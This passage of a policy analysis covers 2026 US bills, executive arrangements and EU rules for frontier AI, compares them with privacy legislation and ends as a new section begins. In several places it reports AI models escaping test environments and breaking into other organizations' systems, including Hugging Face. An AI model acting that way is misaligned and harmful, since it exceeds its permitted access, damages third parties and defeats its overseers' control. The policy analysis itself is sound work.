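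Safety groups disliked the exchange. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned federal law from a floor for state rules into a ceiling. His group had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to loss of control, but wanted a national standard to protect people at least as much as it preempted state law.

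LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but said Congress should not pass it as written. It thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported in a client note, *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, that many observers did not expect the draft to get through committee or the House, because some in industry and various members of Congress opposed it.

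Congress might later have removed the expiry date, as it did in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Even three years is a long time in AI. A state legislature that wanted to respond to a new danger in 2027 would have had to wait until about 2030.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later Obernolte introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors, including Trahan. It partly met LawAI's requests.

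The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, with power to write rules. Its duties grow with a company's size, measured over the previous three years:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A company that also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI must publish a framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year.
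- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the under secretary licenses, to assess its safety work continuously.

Measuring spending as well as revenue improves on SB 53, since a well-funded laboratory with few customers can train a dangerous model. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a flaw, because it lets the under secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation, so a model that needs 10^26 operations today may need far fewer in a few years. The regulator could not bring it back under the law without going to Congress.

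Two other provisions go beyond the state laws. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could no longer comply by publishing a vague one. The bill would also count unauthorized access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, while California counts them only if they cause death or injury. The 2026 episodes in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems during tests would be much more likely to count under the federal bill.

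The verifiers would judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an engineered outbreak that kills a million people. That is 100 expected deaths a year, or an expected loss of $1.3 billion if each death is valued at $13 million, close to the figure federal agencies use. A model that brings users $20 billion in benefits would pass easily.

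People would disagree strongly about whether that result is acceptable, and it depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the true chance were 1 in 500, the expected cost would be $26 billion and the model would fail. A test like this also gives no extra weight to irreversible harm.

### How the emergency power would work

The most important part of H.R. 9925 would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No state has given anyone this power. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out the procedure.

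Suppose a verifier concludes on March 1 that a large developer's unreleased model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and that the developer intends to release it anyway. The verifier has 72 hours, until March 4, to refer the matter to the secretary. The secretary gives the company a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time, and then issues a provisional order on March 4. That order expires after 45 days, on April 18. To keep the model off the market after that, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts another 90 days, until July 17, and can be renewed only with a new finding.

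The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and willful defiance would be a crime.

This is a power to block release, as defined at the start, but it is an emergency power, and developers do not need permission before they launch. How early the secretary could act depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present or impending, not the harm, so it might cover a model that is dangerous today even if nobody is about to misuse it. A court might well read it more strictly.

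Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on these grounds. That would protect developers from improvised federal pressure, but it would probably also end the FTC's already slim chance of getting an injunction to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

The preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's, although the summary mentions no expiry date. It covers state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. Whistleblower protection is not on the list, so California's would probably survive.

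On paper, H.R. 9925 would protect most Californians better than SB 53 does. A 30-day violation could cost a developer $30 million under the federal bill and $1 million under California's law. The SECURE Data Act, by contrast, would have replaced California's privacy law with something weaker. The remaining objection to H.R. 9925 is that, although a state attorney general who opted in could enforce the federal duties, only the commerce secretary could halt a model, and an administration could choose not to use that power.

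### The Senate talks

In September Reuters reported that Senators Cruz, Republican majority leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the terms, as described by two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks.

The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, legally obliging them to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws.

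The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The senators had also not agreed on how much power the government would have. They had published no text by mid-September, and Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety.

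Even so, a Republican majority leader was discussing a federal power to block a private company's product, fourteen months after the Senate had considered a proposal to bar states from regulating AI at all.

### Bills without preemption

In September, Rep. Lori Trahan and Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). By early December three new or revised bills were available, and none would override stronger state laws.

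One was Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, which kept private verifiers and added no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte was not a cosponsor, although Trahan said the two were still talking.

The second was the SAFE AI Act, from Beyer, Sara Jacobs (D-CA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT). They published an outline on November 19 and a draft about two weeks later. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

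The third, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare all three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* and consider SAFE the strongest. Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

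SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which models develop their successors without people. No state law grants a comparable power. The bill's weakness is that, although the emergency power would start almost immediately, most of the other provisions would take 18 months to take effect.

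| | Covers | Audits and testing | Incident reports | Power over a dangerous model | Stricter state laws | Enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Outside audits | Framework must cover incident response | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Overridden for three years if they regulate development | Federal officials and state attorneys general |
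| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July) | Models over 10^26 operations; three tiers of duties | Yearly audit; licensed verifiers for the largest | To the Commerce Department | Suspension for 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reports | US attorney general, state attorneys general who opt in, Commerce |
| Senate talks (September) | The most advanced models | In dispute | No published text | Government can block release | Overridden | Undecided |
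| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Advanced models | Licensed verifiers | Yes | Government can block | Kept | New regulator in Commerce |
| SAFE AI Act (November outline, December draft) | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Commerce can block release; emergency halts | Kept | CAISI and the commerce secretary |

### What the government does without a statute

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025, dropping the word "safety". Congress has never passed a law establishing it, so a commerce secretary can rename it again, shrink it or close it. It cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

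The White House added to this arrangement in 2026 but kept it voluntary. At the start of June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On September 29 he signed another order, together with the accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

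Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. The president's Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

The accord originally had no dates, but in early December the six companies accepted some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If the companies meet these dates, they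 will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them, though Illinois will also require the results to be public.

It is unclear how voluntary this arrangement is in practice. Hashim and colleagues write that a licensing law would in effect formalize what the administration already does, which suggests that developers now treat federal approval as a condition of release. Developers have reason to cooperate, because Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the force, also runs the FTC, which is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. The arrangement could stop a dangerous model sooner than any state law would, but it has no published standard or right of appeal, and the next president could abandon it on the first day.

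The FTC's early privacy work relied on a similar mix of voluntary promises and threatened enforcement.

### What each side wants

The White House still wants one national standard that displaces state laws on development, but it seems less committed to making that standard "minimally burdensome" than it was in March. It reviews models before release, so it has already accepted that some might be too dangerous to publish.

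The leading developers have mostly stopped opposing federal rules in principle. OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory national safety requirements, and its leaders called in early December for standards to keep people in control as AI approaches superintelligence. Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". This doesn't settle which provisions they will accept. A federal floor, which leaves stricter state laws in place, would add a federal regulator to three state ones, and the developers have more to gain from a ceiling, which preempts those laws. At least in votes that counted, no developer has had to choose between a strong federal law without preemption and no federal law.

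State officials want to keep the right to go further than federal law. Officials from both parties fought the moratorium, but it threatened every kind of state AI law, including those on deepfakes and hiring. Only three states, all Democratic, would lose anything under a narrow clause like the one in H.R. 9925. Republican governors may not fight for California's SB 53 as they fought for their own child safety laws.

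Safety groups have the most awkward choice. They want a federal power to block dangerous models, which no state has created, but they also want states to remain free to act in case Congress writes a weak law or an administration ignores it. In June they concluded that the proposed federal duties were too small to justify preempting state law. H.R. 9925 proposed considerably greater duties in exchange for preemption, and the December bills included no preemption.

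### What the Democratic majorities change

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. All the bills described here expire when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The immediate change is that Democrats will decide what gets a hearing. Thune will no longer control the Senate floor and Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee, so the Senate talks will need new terms even if the same people continue them. In the House, Frank Pallone is in line to lead Energy and Commerce. Democrats will be able to call developers and officials to testify and ask what the voluntary reviews have found.

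Congress is now very unlikely to pass a moratorium on state AI laws without also setting federal rules. Such a moratorium failed when Republicans held both chambers, and Democratic leaders would now have to bring it up.

Passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and then Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. SAFE had one Republican sponsor in early December. A Democratic House could pass a federal floor in the spring, but the bill could then fail in the Senate. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state AI laws to outlast the midterms but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard. A federal standard is plausible if it comes out of a bargain with the White House, which will ask for preemption.

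### Where the privacy deadlock has returned

The preemption debate over AI repeats the one over privacy in nearly the same words. Carson's complaint about floors and ceilings closely resembles Californians' objections to the 2022 privacy bill. California Democrats again have the most to protect, and this time two of them, Jacobs and Schiff, are writing the bills. The partnership between Obernolte and Trahan has weakened, as bipartisan cooperation on privacy did in 2024, and Obernolte has not put his name on Trahan's version without preemption.

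Committee jurisdiction may be an obstacle again, as it was for federal privacy bills. None of SAFE's three sponsors sits on Energy and Commerce, and Beyer said they were working with the "committees of jurisdiction" on the text. A bill that covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, liability and a new commerce regulator will fall under several committees.

Private lawsuits have mostly not been an issue in the debate over federal frontier AI legislation. None of the three state frontier laws lets the public sue over a violation, so a federal bill would not have to preserve or override a right to sue like the one in Illinois's biometric privacy act. That removes the half of the privacy bargain that Republican leaders liked least. SAFE's liability rule could revive the dispute, because people harmed by a model would presumably want to invoke the rule in court.

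The frontier bills have also moved in the opposite direction from the privacy bills. Between 2022 and 2026, the leading House privacy bills dropped the right of individuals to sue and broadened their preemption of state law. Between June and December 2026, the frontier bills added a regulator, an emergency power to halt models and, in one case, federal testing, while their preemption shrank and then disappeared. Some of that shift is positioning, since Democrats expected to gain power and sponsors can write anything into a bill that is not about to pass. But H.R. 9925, which had Republican sponsors, already included the emergency power in July, four months before the election.

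Congress never came up with a privacy law strong enough to justify overriding California's. For frontier AI, H.R. 9925 may already be strong enough to justify overriding state laws, at least on paper. Obernolte and Trahan could restore the expiry date from their June draft, which would let states regulate frontier AI again if the commerce secretary did not use the power the bill grants.

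## Where frontier AI differs from privacy, and what that does to the forecast

The federal frontier bills grew stronger during 2026, while the House privacy bills had been getting weaker since 2022. Some of the obstacles that stopped Congress from passing a privacy law may therefore not apply to frontier AI. The table compares seven possible causes. Its last two columns are judgements. "Towards a statute" means that the difference from privacy makes a binding federal safety law more likely than the privacy record alone would suggest.

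| Possible cause | Privacy | Frontier AI | Which way the difference pushes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of regulated firms | Tens of thousands at least | Roughly ten | Towards a statute | Moderate |
| Industry's stake in the status quo | Whole businesses built on unregulated data | Small for audits, large for limits on releases or research | Towards a mild statute | Moderate |
| Visible harm | Scandals, with losses that were often hard to prove | Break-ins by AI agents, but no catastrophe | Towards a statute, probably a narrow one | Moderate |
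| National security interest | Agencies mostly wanted the data | Officials fear what the models can do | Towards federal action, with or without a statute | Strong |
| Committee jurisdiction | Divided | Divided | Neither way | Moderate |
| Public opinion | Wanted rules, gave them low priority | Wants rules, seems to find them more urgent | Slightly towards a statute | Weak |
| Speed of change | Years between major events | Weeks or months | Both ways | Weak |

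### The companies and what they could lose

California estimated that its first privacy law would cost companies up to $55 billion, at no more than $2 million each, which implies at least 27,500 companies in one state. Six companies signed the White House accord on AI, and Microsoft and Amazon would make eight. The FRONTIER Act ties its heavier duties partly to AI spending, which Rep. Obernolte's office presents as a way to spare smaller innovators from federal red tape. A chamber of commerce could tell Congress that small businesses were struggling with different privacy laws, but it could not make the same argument about safety frameworks, because no small business would have to publish one.

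The small number of companies also has a disadvantage for reformers. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups in which each member has little to lose. Eight rich companies can agree on a lobbying position much faster than 27,500 ordinary ones. So the small number probably means fewer opponents without making the opposition weaker.

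How hard companies fight a bill depends on what it would take away from them. Strahilevitz argued that businesses grow up around whatever privacy law permits and then pay to defend it. Advertising companies earned money directly from the uses of data that a privacy law would have restricted. An AI developer that skips a biological test gains only time, though time is valuable when a competitor is about to release a model.

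An audit takes little of a developer's time, but a ban on letting AI systems improve their successors could force it to drop a large part of its research plan. In a letter his office published on November 19, Sen. Hickenlooper of Colorado asked Democratic leaders to consider such a ban (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Faced with proposals like this, developers would probably behave much as the advertising industry did.

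Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes the technology industry as increasingly supportive of regulation. But that support has not yet extended to a specific proposal. The June draft of the Great American AI Act drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

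Investors also have a stake. Smith reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in the days after the midterms. It is hard to say how much of the sell-off was due to safety rules, because Democrats were also planning bills on data centers.

### Harm that people can see

In 1974 the Senate committee dropped the private sector from Ervin's privacy bill partly because it thought it had too little evidence of abuse. Congress has more evidence with AI. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) treats unauthorized cyberattacks by AI models as an established fact and a reason people worry about losing control.

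The White House had started to change its mind before those attacks became public. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. CSIS credits Mythos with significantly increasing the administration's concern about frontier safety. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, talked about an order that would allow models to be released only after they were "proven safe", but the June order was voluntary. Privacy advocates seldom had evidence as persuasive as a demonstration of what a product could do before it hurt anyone.

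Alarming events also tend to produce narrow laws, as the leak of Robert Bork's video rentals did. The June order already follows that pattern. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, officials will use a classified test of advanced cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking might not qualify.

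### National security

The largest and best-documented difference is the role of national security. In privacy, the security agencies often collected the data themselves. Congress did pass a national security measure on privacy in 2024, banning data brokers from selling sensitive data to China and three other countries, in the same year that its general privacy bill collapsed.

The security agencies see AI models themselves as a possible threat. CAISI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. On June 12, 2026, the administration used export control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), an essay by a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, explains that this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. A later version, Fable 5.2, was publicly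 available by December. By contrast, no federal agency has ever taken a social network offline over privacy.

Bullock concludes that Congress urgently needs to legislate. He argues that the government seemed to have been caught off guard and relied on powers that were meant for other purposes and gave Anthropic no due process. He also wants Congress to start building expertise now, because an agency cannot acquire it in a few months and serious intervention might be necessary within two years. Building expertise takes money, and Rep. Trahan's office (2026), which put CAISI's budget at $15 million a year, proposed $100 million.

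The same episode could also make a statute less likely. The White House learned that it could stop a model without asking Congress, and presidents do not usually give up a power they have just used. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over catastrophic risk. Signing it would give President Trump a firmer legal basis for such restrictions but less freedom in how he imposes them. It is unclear which matters more to him.

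### Committees

A frontier AI bill goes through the same committees as a privacy bill, plus those for defense and intelligence. Two Senate Democrats proposed new committees in November. Hickenlooper suggested a select committee on AI. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, proposed a joint House-Senate committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026) describes Senate Democrats as still debating how best to act quickly.

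Neither plan would take bills away from the existing committees. Hickenlooper wants his to complement them, and Van Hollen wants to strengthen their oversight. Ervin's Watergate committee was a select committee too. Its hearings helped create the demand for a privacy law, and then a standing committee cut Ervin's bill down. A new AI committee could likewise draw a lot of public attention without removing any of the obstacles to a bill.

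### What the polls support

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8 percent thought it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 53 percent said too little. In a Fox News poll from May, 77 percent of registered voters called federal action on AI extremely or very urgent (Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*). Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent wanted safety guardrails and 74 percent distrusted the leaders of AI companies.

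Polls seem to conflict on who should write the rules. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, a survey of 1,330 people in February and March, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15 percent wanted the states to, and 33 percent were not sure. Yet *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a compilation by the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that voters trust the states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one.

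Both can be true, because someone may think Washington should lead and still expect a state to do a better job. A question with more options gives a clearer picture. The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority*. Half wanted states to act until Congress passed federal rules, 20 percent wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely, and 16 percent wanted to bar states from regulating AI. So a moratorium with no federal rules is unpopular, but half of voters might accept a federal law that eventually replaced state ones.

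None of this is strong evidence about what Congress will do. A large majority also wanted government rules on personal data in 2000, and Congress passed none. Most of these questions concern AI in general, so respondents may have been thinking about jobs, deepfakes or chatbots for children rather than engineered pathogens.

Whether voters would punish inaction matters more, and observers disagree about that. Bernie Sanders told CNN that AI had been a major campaign issue all over the country, while Smith writes that it was rarely the headline issue.

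### The pace of events

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and Illinois became the third state with a frontier safety law a little over nine months later. The first three state privacy laws took about three years. In Congress, a House bill that would create an emergency power to halt models came only about a year after the Senate voted on a moratorium.

Rapid change gives Congress more occasions to act, since each new model or incident can create one. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June House draft came within weeks of the Illinois legislature's vote and the White House order on AI security.

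It also gives everyone a reason to wait. Safety groups may expect the next incident to lead to a stronger bill, and developers may expect the next Congress to offer a weaker one. The FTC's chairman said in 2001 that it was too soon to write a workable privacy law, and someone can always say the same about a technology that changes every few months. There is too little history to tell which effect is larger.

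### How Congress dealt with earlier technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins studied several cases besides privacy in which Congress had to decide whether to override the states. Their main lesson, which the car emissions case already suggested, is that Congress tends to act once companies fear multiplying state rules more than a single federal rule, but before the state rules are entrenched.

Nutrition labeling law followed a similar course. In the late 1980s many states were considering their own labeling bills, so food manufacturers asked Congress to preempt them. The first Bush administration hesitated, and state leaders feared weak federal rules. Congress then wrote strict rules that states could enforce but not change, and the administration supported them. The FRONTIER Act offers state attorneys general much the same arrangement.

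Vermont's 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food is a less encouraging precedent for the states. It took effect in July 2016, and less than a month later President Obama signed a far weaker federal standard that overrode it. Fu and Phillips-Robins think this happened because three things were true together: Vermont stood alone, most experts thought its rule was misguided, and the rule could easily have spread. Connecticut and Maine had already passed labeling laws that would take effect once enough other states joined them, and about half the states had proposals pending.

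SB 53 differs from Vermont's law in that two other states have copied it and experts mainly criticize it for requiring too little. A state that revived SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases would be much more like Vermont, because it would be the only state with such a ban and the ban would affect models used everywhere.

In other cases Congress acted without waiting for the states to disagree. It created a federal aviation agency in 1958 after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft, which had been flying under separate rules, and expressly barred the states from regulating airline prices and routes only in 1978. Drug regulation also grew through disasters. In 1937 a poisonous liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show the government that a new drug was safe before selling it. Thalidomide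 later caused thousands of birth defects, mostly abroad, and largely in response, Congress made the approval process much stricter in 1962, strengthening the government's power to block a drug's release.

Nuclear power was a federal matter from the beginning because the government had invented it. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated the industry. After accidents in 1961 and 1966, Congress eventually moved regulation to a separate agency. Most of the frontier bills would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American technology exports. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

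### Is the timing right for frontier AI?

In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins found that the feared conflict among state AI laws had not appeared. They thought the case for federal rules was strongest for the development of large models, which is a national industry, and that transparency would be a sensible place to start.

Three states have since passed frontier laws, but the laws barely conflict. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts would add similar ones, and Michigan's would require an audit. The state laws are not yet entrenched, since two have not taken effect and California is not known to have enforced its own. The window for a federal law is therefore probably just opening, and 2027 and 2028 look like better years for one than any later year. This forecast is a judgement that assumes the states do not move faster than expected.

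The opportunity was much shorter for privacy. Until 2021, only California had a comprehensive privacy law, so companies faced one strict state law rather than conflicting ones. By the time several states had laws, California's voters had already entrenched theirs.

The industry's fears don't fit the theory yet. Developers face three similar and fairly mild state laws, while some of the federal alternatives would put government testers inside their offices or let an official halt a release. A company that dislikes regulation would prefer the state laws to those alternatives. If the theory is right, developers will ask for a mild federal ceiling now and will accept a strong one only if the states become much more demanding.

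These cases are also of limited use for prediction because Congress acted in all of them. They help explain how and when Congress overrides the states, but not how often. In privacy, the number of state laws grew from one to 23 and Congress still did not act. The aviation and drug cases may be closer to catastrophic risk anyway, and in those, deaths prompted Congress to act.

### European law as a substitute

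Americans have some privacy protections because of laws passed in Europe. The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive required every member state to regulate personal data. It also generally prohibited sending Europeans' data to countries without "adequate" protection, and the United States did not qualify. This led to the 2000 Safe Harbor agreement, under which the FTC enforced companies' promises to protect European data.

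In 2015 the EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor, an arrangement for transferring personal data to the US. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had complained that Facebook's transfers exposed his data to American surveillance. The court struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020 for similar reasons. In 2022 President Joe Biden signed an order that limited some intelligence collection and set up a review court for Europeans' complaints. The EU approved a third arrangement in 2023, and its General Court upheld it in September 2025. Foreign law had changed how American companies and intelligence agencies handled data, with little help from Congress, whose main contribution was a 2016 act that let Europeans sue under parts of the Privacy Act.

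The GDPR went further: it covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, and fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Microsoft responded by extending the main GDPR rights to its customers everywhere. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with its American company, which took them outside the GDPR.

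The law professor Anu Bradford calls the worldwide influence of European rules the Brussels effect, and argues that it is strongest when a company cannot cheaply make a separate product for Europe. Facebook could separate its European users from the rest by changing its contracts. An AI developer can't easily train a separate model for Europe, so European safety rules could affect Americans more than European privacy rules did.

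The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It imposes extra duties on companies whose models have "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Regulators can also designate smaller models. The companies must test these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice explains how to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

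The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) describes powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

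The European Commission may test these powers soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, over the escapes of AI agents from test environments. But some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such testing, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). The act also may not cover a model that a company uses only in its own American offices.

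A developer can also withhold a model from Europe while releasing it elsewhere, as Meta did with a version of its Llama model in 2024. The risk reports that European officials receive do not automatically reach the American government or public. Unlike Illinois, the EU does not clearly require outside evaluations, according to CSIS.

The AI Act will most likely raise the minimum for testing and reporting at companies that sell in Europe, and do much less about models they don't release. This forecast is tentative because it rests on only four months of history.

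### Four outcomes for the end of 2027

State laws, voluntary federal reviews and the industry accord already coexist, so the outcomes below overlap. They differ in what constrains a developer most at the end of 2027. The percentages in the table are rough judgements, and any of them could easily be ten points off.

The privacy record predicts a lasting patchwork. That outcome is more likely if Democrats cannot settle on one bill. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that they were split in June between compromising with Republicans and pursuing sweeping regulation, and that a leading House Democrat had undercut the bipartisan draft. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) forecasts many bills on AI systems and data centers in January. Privacy bills also competed in 2019 and 2020, and none passed.

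The outcome closest to the present situation is executive arrangements without a statute. Under the June order, developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. This outcome becomes more likely if developers keep cooperating and Congress spends its time on investigations. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) contains a running list of the investigations lawmakers have promised.

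Secrecy is the arrangement's main weakness. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) came out in September. Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats complained in August about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

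A federal ceiling would need a bargain with the White House. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. The most promising version is what Bullock calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress overrides state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports only by enacting strong federal rules on the same subjects. He thinks most AI safety advocates would support that or stay neutral. The June draft was broader. According to the Washington Examiner, Trahan's office said the draft would also have overridden a California law on disclosing training data.

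A federal floor has the most support among safety advocates but is the hardest option to enact. According to Hickenlooper's letter, Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Even then, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster and eleven to override a veto. Some compromises would leave states a smaller role. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung 2026), a law review article, discusses combining federal minimums with waivers similar to California's exemption on car emissions.

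| Outcome | Rough chance | Signs to watch in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting patchwork | 25% | Companies miss the accord's deadlines without consequences; Massachusetts or Michigan passes a frontier law; California brings its first SB 53 case |
| Executive arrangements | 45% | The White House publishes its testing framework; a developer delays a release after a federal review; Commerce uses export controls on another model |
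| Federal ceiling | 20% | Obernolte and Trahan sponsor the same text again; the preemption clause lists specific subjects; the White House endorses a power to block release |
| Federal floor | 10% | Several Senate Republicans sponsor a bill without preemption; developers endorse one; Trump stops asking for preemption |

The two statutory outcomes together come to 30 percent, far higher than the privacy record alone would justify. Most of the difference comes from national security, and some from the small number of companies.

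A fatal incident would probably change these odds more than any sign in the table. Congress passed the 1938 drug law less than a year after Elixir Sulfanilamide began killing people. It might act as quickly on AI, but the law would probably be about whatever had just gone wrong.

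## What a privacy-style system would miss in catastrophic risk

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On August 10, a California emergency official told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The break-in was the first serious test of governing AI through a combination of sectoral statutes, the FTC and state laws, an arrangement that a privacy-style outcome would make permanent.

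Nobody was hurt in that test, but a catastrophe would raise seven questions about the same arrangement: whether it acts before harm, whether it covers models that a company uses only internally, who sees the evidence, who can stop a model, who has the expertise, whether it covers open-weight and foreign developers, and whether it can compensate victims.

### The break-ins of 2026

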